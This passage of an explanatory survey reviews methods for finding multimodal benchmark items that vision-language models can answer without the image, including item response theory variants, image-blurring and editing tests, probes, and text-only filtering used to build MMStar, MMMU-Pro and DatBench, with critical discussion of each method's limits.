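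The scores also depend on a correct answer key. When Yang and colleagues deliberately gave one item a wrong label, its total information fell from 4.6 to −13.8 nats.

### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains how it applies to benchmarks, with AI models as the test-takers. A common version is:

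P(correct) = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A model's ability is θ, and an item's difficulty is b. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, determines how quickly that chance changes with ability. If a is 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and a model one unit below it 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item hardly distinguishes the two models. Researchers estimate all the values together by finding the ones that make the observed answers most likely.

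Discrimination can help find faulty items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives examples of items with discrimination near or below zero, on which some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse. The answer key may be wrong for such items. But *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the estimates describe items only relative to the models tested, and that the difficulty estimate becomes unstable when discrimination is close to zero.

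The theory also helps shorten a test. An item reveals most about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025), so a few well-chosen items can replace many that are far too easy or too hard.

However, ordinary item response theory cannot detect modality bias, because the mosquito question and a question that needs its diagram could have the same difficulty and discrimination.

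### M3IRT: separate abilities for image and text

Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, addressed this by testing models on each item with both inputs, with the image only, with the text only and with neither. They then split each model's ability into four parts:

ability = base + image + text + cross-modal

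The image part counts only when the model receives the image, the text part only when it receives the text, and the cross-modal part only when it receives both. Difficulty and discrimination have the same four parts. Of the two versions, M2IRT adds the parts into a single ability and a single difficulty, and M3IRT treats them as separate dimensions.

The name "cross-modal difficulty" is confusing because M2IRT subtracts this part from the base difficulty when both inputs are present, so a high value means that having both makes the item much easier. One MMMU item with a high value shows a graph of a duck's velocity and asks at what point the duck stopped moving forward. Another item, with a low value, could be answered from knowledge of artists without looking at the picture.

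To test whether these estimates help select good items, Uebayashi and colleagues took about 1,000 questions each from MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench and added an equal number of corrupted ones. They corrupted items by replacing the image, the text, or every part with material from other items. They then held out each of up to 24 models in turn, fitted the method to the other models' answers, chose a small subset of questions for the held-out model, and estimated its rank.

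The table shows results for subsets containing 10% of the pool. The first figure is the rank correlation with the original benchmark, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The figure in brackets is the share of corrupted items in the subset.

| Selection method | MMMU | MathVista | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3IRT | 0.89 (9%) | 0.92 (5%) | 0.94 (14%) |
| M2IRT | 0.96 (4%) | 0.81 (1%) | 0.94 (5%) |
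| Ordinary item response theory | 0.50 (32%) | 0.81 (27%) | 0.86 (31%) |
| Random | 0.77 (31%) | 0.89 (29%) | 0.86 (34%) |

Both multimodal versions avoided most of the corrupted items. The absolute shares are uncertain, because random selection picked 30% corrupted items from a half-corrupted pool, when it should have picked about 50%. On MathVista, M2IRT picked the fewest corrupted items but ranked the models less accurately than random selection did, so choosing good items does not always preserve the ranking.

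Swapping images and texts creates cruder faults than the language priors in real benchmarks. An item whose question doesn't match its photograph may be unanswerable, while the mosquito item is coherent. M3IRT's success at avoiding corrupted items is therefore only indirect evidence that it can find text-dominant ones.

The estimated abilities are another reason for caution. On MMMU, M3IRT gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest possible text ability and a cross-modal ability of zero. On SEED-Bench, it did the reverse. Tasks differ between benchmarks, but so many estimates at the limits of the allowed range suggest that the answers didn't firmly determine how to divide a model's ability between the parts.

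Uebayashi and colleagues also asked nine crowd workers to answer 200 questions from each benchmark with both inputs and with each input alone. They compared M3IRT's cross-modal difficulty with how much the workers gained from having both inputs instead of the better single input. The correlation was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.09 on MMMU and −0.15 on MathVista. But the workers got only 41% of the MMMU questions and 23% of the MathVista questions right with both inputs, so their answers provide little evidence of which inputs those questions require.

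### SRCoD: combining the two approaches

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, argue that models' answers alone can give a misleading picture of an item. If most of the tested models read charts badly, they will fail a chart question even when they have everything they need. LSMI's estimates don't come from those models' answers, but they can't show whether models use the evidence in an item. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, SRCoD, starts from the LSMI estimates and corrects them using the answers of 14 models. It works as follows:

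1. Run every model on each item under four conditions: options only, image and options, question and options, and everything.
2. Calculate the item's four LSMI values and convert them into a structural prior, an initial estimate of how far the item is redundant, image-dominant, text-dominant and synergistic.
3. Fit a response equation to the models' answers, using the LSMI values as a starting point for the item's difficulty and discrimination.
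4. Use the fitted equation to predict how a model of average ability would do under each condition, and convert the four predictions into the final profile.

The response equation follows M3IRT's approach:

P(correct) = σ(Σ φ_k × (a_k θ_k − b_k))

The sum covers the base, image, text and joint parts, and φ_k is 1 if part k is active and 0 otherwise. Only the base part is active in the options-only condition, and all four parts are active when the model receives the full input.

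For the structural prior, SRCoD adds up the LSMI values to get the information available from the image, from the text and from both together. The redundant score is the smaller of the two single-input amounts. The image-dominant score is how much more information the image provides than the text, or zero if it provides less, and the text-dominant score is the reverse. The synergistic score is how much more information both inputs provide together than the more informative one provides alone. SRCoD then uses a softmax to convert the four scores into shares that add up to 100%.

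Training penalises SRCoD when the final profile differs from this prior. The penalty is larger when the prior clearly favours one kind of item and disappears when the four shares are nearly equal. The models' answers therefore have the most influence where LSMI's estimate is least certain.

### One item worked through

Suppose the fitted equation predicts these success rates for an item:

| Options only | Image and options | Question and options | Everything |
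|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

SRCoD calculates four dependence scores from them:

redundant = the lower single-input rate − options only = 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05

image-dominant = image − the higher of text and options only = 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40

text-dominant = text − the higher of image and options only = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

synergistic = everything − the higher single-input rate = 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05

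Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The text-dominant share is 1.49 / 4.26, or about 35%. The redundant and synergistic shares are about 25% each, and the image-dominant share is about 16%. SRCoD labels the item text-dominant, the category with the largest share.

The 35% is not the probability that the label is correct. The dependence scores lie between −1 and 1, which keeps the shares close together. Even if models always answered an item correctly with the question and never without it, its text-dominant share would be only 53%. The original success rates are easier to interpret and should accompany the profile.

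Unlike the Shapley-based labels, the profile separates redundant from synergistic items. If both single-input rates in the example were 0.70, the redundant score would be 0.45 and the synergistic score 0.05, whereas rates of 0.25 would give scores of 0 and 0.50.

### Comparison with human labels

Zhang and colleagues created human labels for 1,000 items each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. To avoid the problem with Uebayashi and colleagues' crowd workers, they kept only items that at least two of three people answered correctly when shown the full item. Five people then answered each item from the image and options, and five others answered it from the question and options. The researchers counted an input as sufficient if at least three of the five people who saw it answered correctly.

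One item asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with the state highlighted. People could answer it from either input, so it is redundant. A question about the colour of a sidewalk is text-dominant because people guessed grey without the picture. An item asking for the colour of the chair next to a blue couch is synergistic because people need the question to know which object matters and the picture to see its colour.

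The table shows how often each method gave the same label as people.

| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| LSMI alone | 0.464 | 0.265 | 0.309 | 0.346 |
| Raw accuracy differences | 0.353 | 0.503 | 0.388 | 0.415 |
| Ordinary item response theory | 0.507 | 0.384 | 0.494 | 0.462 |
| M3IRT | 0.570 | 0.486 | 0.618 | 0.558 |
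| SRCoD | 0.607 | 0.548 | 0.685 | 0.613 |

SRCoD beat M3IRT by an average of 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.9), which is too large a lead to be sampling noise. But M3IRT had already achieved most of the improvement over raw accuracy differences. LSMI alone did little better than chance on MMMU, and simply averaging its profile with M3IRT's gave at best 0.53, less than M3IRT alone. LSMI's estimates therefore seem to help only when the method can discount the unreliable ones.

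The comparison doesn't include the baseline of always giving the most common label, which was hard to beat in Lin and colleagues' tests. SRCoD probably did more than repeat the most common label, because its macro-F1 was 0.600. Macro-F1 weights the four labels equally, so a method that always gave the same label could score at most 0.25.

The human labels contain errors too. A majority of five people guessing on a two-option item, a format that occurs in ScienceQA, will be right half the time. An item that needs both inputs would then keep its synergistic label only a quarter of the time. With four options, it would keep the label about 80% of the time. Agreement between the annotators was only moderate in the single-input conditions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 for the image and 0.63 for the question, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

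### Corrupted pools and small sets of models

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the ranking test on pools in which half the items were corrupted. SRCoD chose subsets equal to 5% to 25% of the size of the clean benchmark. At 10% and above, its subsets ranked the 14 models almost exactly as the full benchmark did on SEED-Bench, and it was the best method on MMMU. On ScienceQA, it performed about as well as M3IRT. The models ranged from LLaVA-7B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and such large differences in ability make a ranking easier to preserve.

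SRCoD's advantage over M3IRT was clearer when fewer models were available. Zhang and colleagues refitted both methods with random sets of 4 to 12 models and measured how much of its original agreement with the human labels each method kept. With four or six models, M3IRT's agreement dropped clearly, while SRCoD's stayed closer to its original level. SRCoD also did better when all the models were small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

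The labels generalised to models not used in the fitting. Zhang and colleagues left out all Qwen models, labelled the items of ScienceQA and SEED-Bench using the rest, and then tested the Qwen models on each group of items. They did the same with the Ministral family. On items labelled synergistic, the held-out models scored 11 to 23 points higher with all the inputs than with the better single input. On items labelled text-dominant, they scored 11 to 40 points higher with the question than with the image or the options alone. These are group averages, so many individual items could still be mislabelled.

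Some errors come from weaknesses the models share. Zhang and colleagues report that poor understanding of molecular diagrams can make an item look more synergistic than it is, and that difficulty reading contingency tables can hide what the image contributes. LSMI's prior reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### Using labels that are right about 61% of the time

Only 61% of the labels match the human ones, which is too few for a benchmark designer to delete items automatically. The labels are more useful for deciding which items people should review first. A designer could also hand-label a random sample to estimate how often each label is wrong, then compare the mix of labels between subjects.

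A designer who wants to find items that can be answered from the text would review both text-dominant and redundant ones, so mislabeling one as the other does no harm. Agreement on that simpler choice may be higher than 61%, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it. The success rate with the question and options may be enough to find these items. In the worked example, that rate is 0.70, compared with 0.25 for the options alone, which is already reason to review the item. SRCoD's additional runs are most useful for finding items that can be answered from the image alone and for identifying synergistic items to keep. All of this applies only to multiple-choice benchmarks, the only kind on which Zhang and colleagues tested SRCoD.

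An estimate based on models' answers can differ from human judgments without being wrong, because models and annotators may know different things. When the benchmark is meant to evaluate models, a high text-only success rate among models is a reason to review an item even if people needed the image.

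## Changing the image to see whether the answer moves

A text-only test doesn't show whether a model uses the image when it has one. A model may answer "yellow" to the question about the ripe banana both with and without the photograph. If the banana is recoloured blue, a model that uses the photograph should answer "blue", while one that relies on the question will still answer "yellow".

Researchers alter images in two main ways. They blur or cover the part that the question is about, which should make the model less sure of its answer, or they edit the image so that a different answer becomes correct. Both are more direct than looking at attention weights. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) cites experiments in which altering the input features was a more faithful guide than attention to what a model had used.

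### The Visual Sensitivity Index

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, introduced the Visual Sensitivity Index, which measures how much a model's output shifts after a blur. It has no connection with VSI-Bench. Zhang calculates it for each item as follows:

1. Take the main noun phrase from the question. "Is there a spoon in the image?" gives "spoon".
2. Use Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a description, to draw a box around the spoon, and SAM, a model that separates objects from their background, to trace its outline. If Grounding DINO finds nothing with enough confidence, use the whole image.
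3. Apply a strong Gaussian blur to that region.
4. Run the model on the original and blurred images, and compare the probabilities it gives to the possible first tokens of its answer.

Visual Sensitivity Index = D(p_original ‖ p_blurred)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the index is zero if the blur changes nothing.

Zhang tested six models on POPE, MMVP (questions about basic visual features) and HallusionBench (visual illusions, charts and diagrams), and counted an item as insensitive if its index was below 0.05. Between 40% and 97% of items were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. The share was usually lowest on POPE (42% across the six models) and highest on HallusionBench.

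The model's output can change even when the index is below 0.05. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the index is 0.037. A fall from 0.55 to 0.40 gives 0.046, even though the model's answer switches to "no". The index is also less responsive when the model starts out very confident. A fall from 0.999 to 0.96 gives only 0.036, although the odds in favour of "yes" drop from 999:1 to 24:1.

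Some items count as insensitive because of the region that Zhang blurred. About half of POPE's questions ask about objects that aren't in the image, yet Grounding DINO found a region for more than 97% of the items, so it must often have selected some other object. Blurring a fork shouldn't change a correct "no" to a question about a spoon, so an unchanged answer there doesn't show that the model ignored the image. Zhang attributes the high share of insensitive items on HallusionBench partly to charts and diagrams, where blurring one region is less informative.

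Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 333 of the 500 POPE questions by repeating a meaningless token. Zhang excluded these outputs when calculating accuracy but kept the items when calculating how many were insensitive.

### Is insensitivity a property of the item?

Zhang argues that insensitivity is a property of the items rather than the models, because different models tend to be insensitive on the same items. Zhang ranked the items by their index for each model and compared the rankings for each pair of models. The average rank correlation was 0.40 (0.55 on POPE, 0.34 on MMVP and 0.32 on HallusionBench). It was modestly higher for models from the same family (0.51) than for models from different families (0.37).

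These correlations are well above chance, so the items clearly matter, but at a correlation of 0.40 much of the ranking still depends on the model. Every model also received the same blurred region. If Grounding DINO selected the wrong object, the six models could not be expected to react to the blur, and their agreement would partly reflect that mistake.

Models also do not necessarily get insensitive items wrong. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of items and on none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it was wrong on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive fifth. A low index alone is therefore a poor reason to remove an item.

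### What the encoder probe shows

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal representations to find out what information they contain. Zhang used probes to check whether the six models' image encoders captured the blur. For each model, a probe had to distinguish the blurred images from the originals using only the encoder's output. The test used 83 items from POPE and MMVP to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive.

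The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but the blur changed the models' most likely first token on only 2% to 11% of the items. On items that Qwen3-VL-8B was sensitive to, the probes were right 86% to 91% of the time, and the models changed their answers more often. Zhang concludes that the encoders pass on information about the change but the language models often don't use it.

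The probe doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it detects the blur, not the loss of evidence. A person can notice that part of a photograph is blurry and still recognise the spoon. So the probe's accuracy can't rule out that the blur was too weak, although Zhang argues that it does. A probe trained to detect the spoon itself would show whether the blur had removed the information the model needed.

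Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the change on 41.5% of 200 items when Zhang blurred the selected region and on 42.0% when Zhang covered a patch instead, so a stronger blur might not have made much difference. Blurring the whole image reduced the share to 6.0%, so the model does respond to images, but it may often get the information it needs from outside the selected region.

### Evidence elsewhere in the image

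Lan and colleagues also found clearer signs that the rest of the image can support an answer. They took POPE questions about objects that were present, where the correct answer was "yes", and altered the objects in three ways. Seven models answered "yes" 93% to 99% of the time with the original images, and 67% to 94% of the time when the researchers blacked out the object's exact outline. A blacked-out shape can still suggest the object, such as a baseball glove, but when the researchers hid the shape too by covering the whole box around the object, the models still answered "yes" 44% to 84% of the time.

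In the third test, they used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one. The correct answer was now "no", but the six models in this test still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time.

The question text alone doesn't explain these answers, because six of the seven models answered "yes" at most once in 300 questions when Lan and colleagues gave them a completely black image. The rest of the scene must have prompted most of the "yes" answers, perhaps because a baseball field makes a glove seem likely. A language prior can therefore depend on the image, since the model first recognises the scene and then infers what it usually contains.

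Counting only changed answers would miss part of the effect, because many answers stayed the same even though the model had become much less certain. The average probability of "yes" fell from 93% with the original images to 77% with the outline blacked out and 61% with the box covered.

### Edits that change the correct answer

Editing an image so that a different answer becomes correct is a stricter test than blurring it, because a model that keeps its old answer is now wrong. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of images from *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether knowledge of familiar subjects interferes with counting and identification. In one pair, an ostrich has two legs in the first image and three in the second, and the question for both is "How many legs does this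 animal have?"

Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. It kept its original answer on 131 of those 138 after the edit. When Zhou and colleagues changed the question to "Count the legs of this animal", the edit left 120 of 132 answers unchanged.

The model may have failed to detect the third leg, or it may have detected it and still given the familiar answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhou and colleagues trained probes to read a count from each layer of the language model, using ordinary counting questions that the model had answered correctly. They then applied the probes to the edited images.

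When the 3-billion-parameter model gave the familiar count, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases, compared with 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The familiar count then overtook the true count in later layers. The model probably had some information about the extra leg in these cases, but it may not have detected the leg in the rest. Searching many layers also gives the probe many chances to exceed 50% by accident. Counting how often it exceeded 50% for an arbitrary wrong number would help estimate how often this happens.

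*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) looked for hidden visual knowledge in the models' answers instead. Across three models, drawing eight answers rather than one raised the chance that at least one was correct by 15 to 22 points. The paper takes this as evidence that the models had seen the relevant detail, but eight tries also allow more lucky guesses. Repeating the test without the image would show how much of the gain came from luck.

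### Where in the network the familiar answer wins

Zhou and colleagues next tested which layers affected the 3-billion-parameter model's answer. They ran the model on a normal image, but at one layer they replaced its internal state at the last position of the prompt with the state from the edited image. They measured how far the output moved towards the edited count, using the difference between the two counts' scores before softmax.

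Replacing the state in the early and middle layers had little effect. The shift was 0.067 just before layer 27 (of 36, numbered from zero), 0.223 just after it and 0.301 at the end. Nearly all of the increase at layer 27 came from its attention step, where the last position draws information from the image and the question.

The state at the end of the network determines the output, so the final shift of 0.301 is the full average effect of the edit. It multiplies the odds of the edited count relative to the familiar one by only about 1.35, too little to overturn a strong preference for "two".

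Earlier layers may have processed the edit even though replacing their states had little effect. Zhou and colleagues replaced the state at only one position and left the original image tokens in place, so after an early replacement, later layers could still get the old count from those tokens. The jump at layer 27 probably marks the point where the last position has collected much of the visual information about the count.

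They tested this causally only in the smallest model. They found a similar correlation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-7B, where changes in the probes' readings consistently predicted changes in the output only in the later layers.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, also looked for where in the model priors override images, and found that this happens in the pathway models normally use to process images. Amplifying that pathway's attention heads recovered the image-based answer for only 12% to 33% of the overridden images.

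### Progressive blur on RePOPE

Zhou and colleagues also measured insensitivity on 12 benchmarks with a test that doesn't need edited pairs. They blurred each image at seven increasing strengths and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level. On average across the benchmarks, 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers never changed, compared with 29% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 48% for LLaVA.

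The result on RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels and no ambiguous items (*RePOPE*, 2025), looks the most damaging. Accuracy fell from 92.7% on the original images to 56.8% at the strongest blur. But about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark rewards answers that don't respond to the missing detail.

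A model that always uses the image could produce almost the same figures. Suppose it answers correctly about 93% of the time when the image is clear, and says "no" when the object isn't visible. As the blur increases, its "yes" answers change to "no" and its "no" answers stay the same. About half of its answers would never change, about 93% of those unchanged answers would be correct, and its overall accuracy would fall to about 50%. Lan and colleagues recorded "no" answers with black images, which suggests that many models behave this way. Reporting the unchanged "yes" and "no" answers separately would test this explanation.

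Requiring the same answer at all seven levels means that few models will pass by chance, but a model that defaults to "no" will still give the same answer every time.

Over all 42,078 items, each model's accuracy at the strongest blur was within four points of its text-only accuracy. On average, then, the blur had removed nearly everything the models could use, so this last step of the test was close to a text-only test. An answer that stays the same at this step may match what the model would guess without the image, but the model could still have used the image when it was clear.

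### Scoring the prior

If strong language priors cause a model's answers to stay the same when the image changes, it helps to measure the strength of those priors separately. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using a task in which models fill a blank in a caption. One caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach." From the text alone, a model guesses "volleyball", but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

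linguistic prior = P(text-only guess) / [P(text-only guess) + P(correct word)]

The model computes both probabilities without the image. If it gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.05, the score is 0.60 / 0.65, or 0.92. The score measures how strongly the text favours a wrong answer. It doesn't identify items that models can answer from the text, because the two probabilities are the same whenever the text-only guess is correct, which makes the score 0.5.

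The second measure, cross-modal coverage, is the share of relevant visual details that the caption already mentions:

cross-modal coverage = relevant details in the caption / all relevant details in the image

A language model lists details in the image. Human annotators then choose the relevant ones, add any that are missing and mark which ones the caption mentions. If the caption mentions three of four details, coverage is 0.75.

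Across 2,839 captions, all five models were less likely to fill the blank correctly when the prior score was higher, and four of them were more likely to succeed when coverage was higher. The first result is partly due to how the score is defined, since it is lowest when the model can guess the correct word from the text alone.

To find out whether the models had understood the picture, Fang, Chen and colleagues asked three kinds of yes/no question: whether soccer was present, whether the women were playing it, and whether the women were playing volleyball. When models kept their wrong text-only guess, they usually answered the first two kinds correctly, but got only 16% to 30% of the third kind right. They could have failed to reject the misleading detail, or they could have had a general tendency to say "yes", since the correct answer was "yes" for the first two kinds and "no" for the third.

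When a model had answered all these questions correctly, a strong prior rarely overrode the picture. Even when the prior score was at least 0.99, meaning the wrong guess was at least 99 times as likely as the correct word, the models filled the blank correctly 90% to 96% of the time. This was only 2 to 8 percentage points lower than with weaker priors. A high prior score therefore doesn't show that a particular answer came from the text.

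Vankadaru and DuTell found that blurring an image made models rely on it less, whether the prior was weak or strong.

### A control for unchanged answers

To find out why an answer stayed the same after a blur, researchers can also test the item with the relevant region completely covered, with the whole image removed, and with the image edited so that a different answer is correct. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

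| Explanation | Region covered | Image removed | Correct answer changed by an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows its prior whatever the image shows | Same | Same | Same |
| The model uses the image but would guess the same answer without it | Same | Same | Changes |
| Other parts of the image support the answer | Same | Changes | Changes |
| The blur was too weak | Changes | Changes | Changes |

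The second row covers the banana and the default "no" on POPE. Only editing the image distinguishes these cases from ones where the model ignores the image. The first row also fits a model that can't make out the edited detail, so researchers need to check separately that the model can see such details.

Covering a region can also change an answer simply because the image looks damaged. Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Vanishes*, control for this by also covering a random or irrelevant region of the same size. They measure the model's margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer, and compare the two drops:

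specific effect = drop in margin with the relevant region covered − drop with the other region covered

On questions about disease in photographs of the retina, covering the relevant region lowered the accuracy of InternVL3.5-38B by 17.0 points, while covering a random region raised it by 1.9. The drop was therefore specific to the relevant region. On questions about surgical images, covering the instruments lowered one small model's accuracy from 72.7% to 36.7%, but covering random areas of the same size lowered it to 51.3%, a drop more than half as large. Zhang's index has no comparison with random regions, so some of the items it counts as sensitive may only be sensitive to blurring in general.

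*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) gives a model only the relevant objects, then only the irrelevant ones. The model passes if it keeps its original answer in the first case and changes it in the second.

Editing the image is the most informative of these tests but also the hardest to prepare. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) requires each edit to change one object or attribute, make one wrong option clearly true and make the original answer clearly false. Its image editor succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 attempts. The edit must also remove any other evidence for the old answer. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) notes that an unchanged answer may be valid if such evidence remains.

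*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) first checks that models can answer the questions about the unedited images. It then separates wrong answers that match what one would normally expect from other errors. If a model says an ostrich edited to have three legs has two, the prior is a plausible cause, whereas an answer of "five" suggests the model miscounted.

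## Removing items that models answer without the image

The most direct way to remove biased items from a benchmark is to run models on it without the images and delete the items they answer correctly. This requires only an answer key, whereas the hand-written filters behind VSI-Bench-Debiased required someone to notice the patterns first. Designers still have to choose which models to use, how many times each model answers an item, and how many correct answers are enough to remove it.

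In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen and colleagues used such a filter to build MMStar. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used one to make *MMMU-Pro*, a harder version of MMMU. The DatologyAI Team filtered 33 existing datasets to make the DatBench suite. Asadi and colleagues proposed B-Clean, which cleans a benchmark for a particular comparison between models.

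| Filter | Filter pool | Answers per model | Removal rule | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 8 language models | 1 | At least 3 models are right | 48% |
| MMMU-Pro | 4 language models | 10 | At least 3 models are right more than 5 times | Not reported |
| DatBench | 27 vision-language models | 1 | The number of models that are right reaches a threshold, which varies by dataset | 54% |
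| B-Clean | The 3 models under comparison | 1 | Any model is right | 74% to 77% |

### MMStar and MMMU-Pro

MMStar started with 22,401 questions from six benchmarks, including AI2D, ScienceQA and MMMU. Its filter used GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and six open-weight language models with at least 20 billion parameters. Without the images, at least six of the eight models correctly answered 57.2% of the ScienceQA questions and 46.2% of the AI2D questions. The filter removed every question that three or more models answered correctly, leaving 11,607. Some of the removed questions were probably sound, since eight models guessing at random would give at least three correct answers on about a third of four-option questions.

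Three experts then chose 1,500 of the remaining questions, 250 for each of six abilities. They checked that each answer depended on the image and favoured questions that required advanced skills. They judged difficulty from the results of 16 vision-language models.

On the finished benchmark, no language model scored above 26.4% without images, and the chance level was 24.6%. The rule nearly guarantees this result for the eight models in the filter pool, because at most two of them had answered each remaining question correctly, so their average could hardly exceed 25%. The other 14 language models are a fairer check, but none had more than 13 billion parameters, so their results don't show how a stronger model would do.

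Scores with images also fell. InternVL-Chat-V1.2 averaged 69.3% on the six source benchmarks but scored 43.7% on MMStar, while InternLM-XComposer2 fell from 72.0% to 55.4%. GPT-4V trailed both on the source benchmarks, at 66.0%, but came first on MMStar with 57.1% when given high-resolution images. With low-resolution images, it scored 46.1%. The experts' preference for difficult questions lowered all of these MMStar scores, so the drops don't measure how much models had gained from answering without the image. The scores date from 2024 and are too old to indicate how current models do on MMStar.

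MMMU-Pro's filter is much less likely to remove an item because models guessed the answer by luck. Yue and colleagues asked each of four open-weight language models every question ten times and required an answer even when the model responded that the image was necessary. On a four-option question, a model that makes a new random guess each time has only a 2% chance of being right more than five times out of ten, and the filter removed a question only if three models passed that threshold. Lucky removals are more likely if a model repeats the same guess on every try.

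The options in some questions reveal the answer. In one question, the model must label the five stages of a bacteriophage infection in a figure. Only one option gives the labels A to E in the order in which the stages normally occur, and Llama-3-70B chose it while stating that it couldn't see the image.

From the questions that passed the filter, Yue and colleagues sampled 60 in each of 30 subjects. Experts rejected another 70 that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730. Two further changes made the benchmark harder:

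- **More options.** GPT-4o proposed extra wrong answers, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people reviewed the results twice. Most questions went from four options to ten.
- **Screenshots.** Annotators displayed each question and its picture on a simulated screen, varied the fonts and backgrounds, and captured the result as a screenshot or photograph. The model receives only this image and has to read the question from it.

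The overall MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option score and the screenshot score. The table shows accuracy in percent at each stage for four of the models.

| Model | MMMU | Filtered, four options | Ten options | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
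| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 |

The overall scores were 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than on MMMU, but the filter accounts for only a small part of the drop. GPT-4o lost about 17.3 points. Filtering the questions accounts for 4.4 of these, adding options for 10.7, and the screenshots, which make up half of the overall score, for 2.2. The 4.4 figure is approximate because the MMMU column comes from a different sample of questions.

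Adding options lowers scores partly because fewer random guesses are correct. A model that knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 64.7% with four options and 59.0% with ten. GPT-4o scored 54.0% with ten, so it probably chose some of the new wrong answers more often than random guessing would. Yue and colleagues observed that models often chose the closest option instead of working out a definite answer.

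The screenshots test whether a model can read a question from an image and reason about it, but a model that has read the question can still answer from general knowledge. VILA-1.5-40B fell from 12th of 22 models on MMMU to 21st on the screenshots, which probably reflects trouble with this format more than any earlier reliance on text. The filter itself hardly changed the ranking, and the top eight models stayed in the same order.

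### Should one correct guess remove an item?

DatBench used a much larger filter pool of 27 vision-language models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. After converting many multiple-choice questions to open ones, the DatologyAI Team ran every model on the text alone. They set a threshold number of correct models for removing an item, which varied by dataset based on how many models got its items right and how easy the answers were to guess. The threshold was 8 for RealWorldQA, 6 for MMMU-Pro and MMBench, 5 for AI2D, and 1 for most datasets with open answers. If 27 models guessed randomly on a four-option question, roughly 6 would be correct.

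The paper describes the rule inconsistently. In the main text, a threshold of 1 means that one correct answer is enough to remove an item, but a figure caption requires more correct answers than the threshold, which would mean at least two.

The filter removed 72.07% of the "general" category, compared with 47.8% of the mathematics questions and 16.4% of those about diagrams and tables. The general figure mostly reflects one dataset, VQA v2, which supplied 214,354 of the category's 220,413 items. The filter must have removed between 71% and 74% of VQA v2, regardless of how many items it removed from the other two datasets.

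The DatologyAI Team justify the threshold of 1 by arguing that a model is very unlikely to guess an open answer exactly. This is reasonable for a long phrase or an unusual number on a chart, but many answers in VQA v2 are as short as "yes", "white" or "2". If each of 27 models independently had a 10% chance of saying "white", at least one would be right 94% of the time. The team set higher thresholds of 4 and 6 for two counting datasets, CountBench and TallyQA, because their answers are usually small numbers, which are easy to guess. A question whose answer is "2" can therefore stay in TallyQA after several correct guesses, but would be removed from VQA v2 after one.

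The design of VQA v2 gives a stronger reason to doubt the 72% figure. Each question is paired with two images that have different answers, so a single model that gives a fixed answer without seeing the images can be right on at most 50% of paired items. A removal rate above 70% must therefore come partly from combining different models' guesses. If one model answers "yes" and another answers "no", the filter deletes both items of a yes/no pair, even though the question alone doesn't determine which answer belongs to which image.

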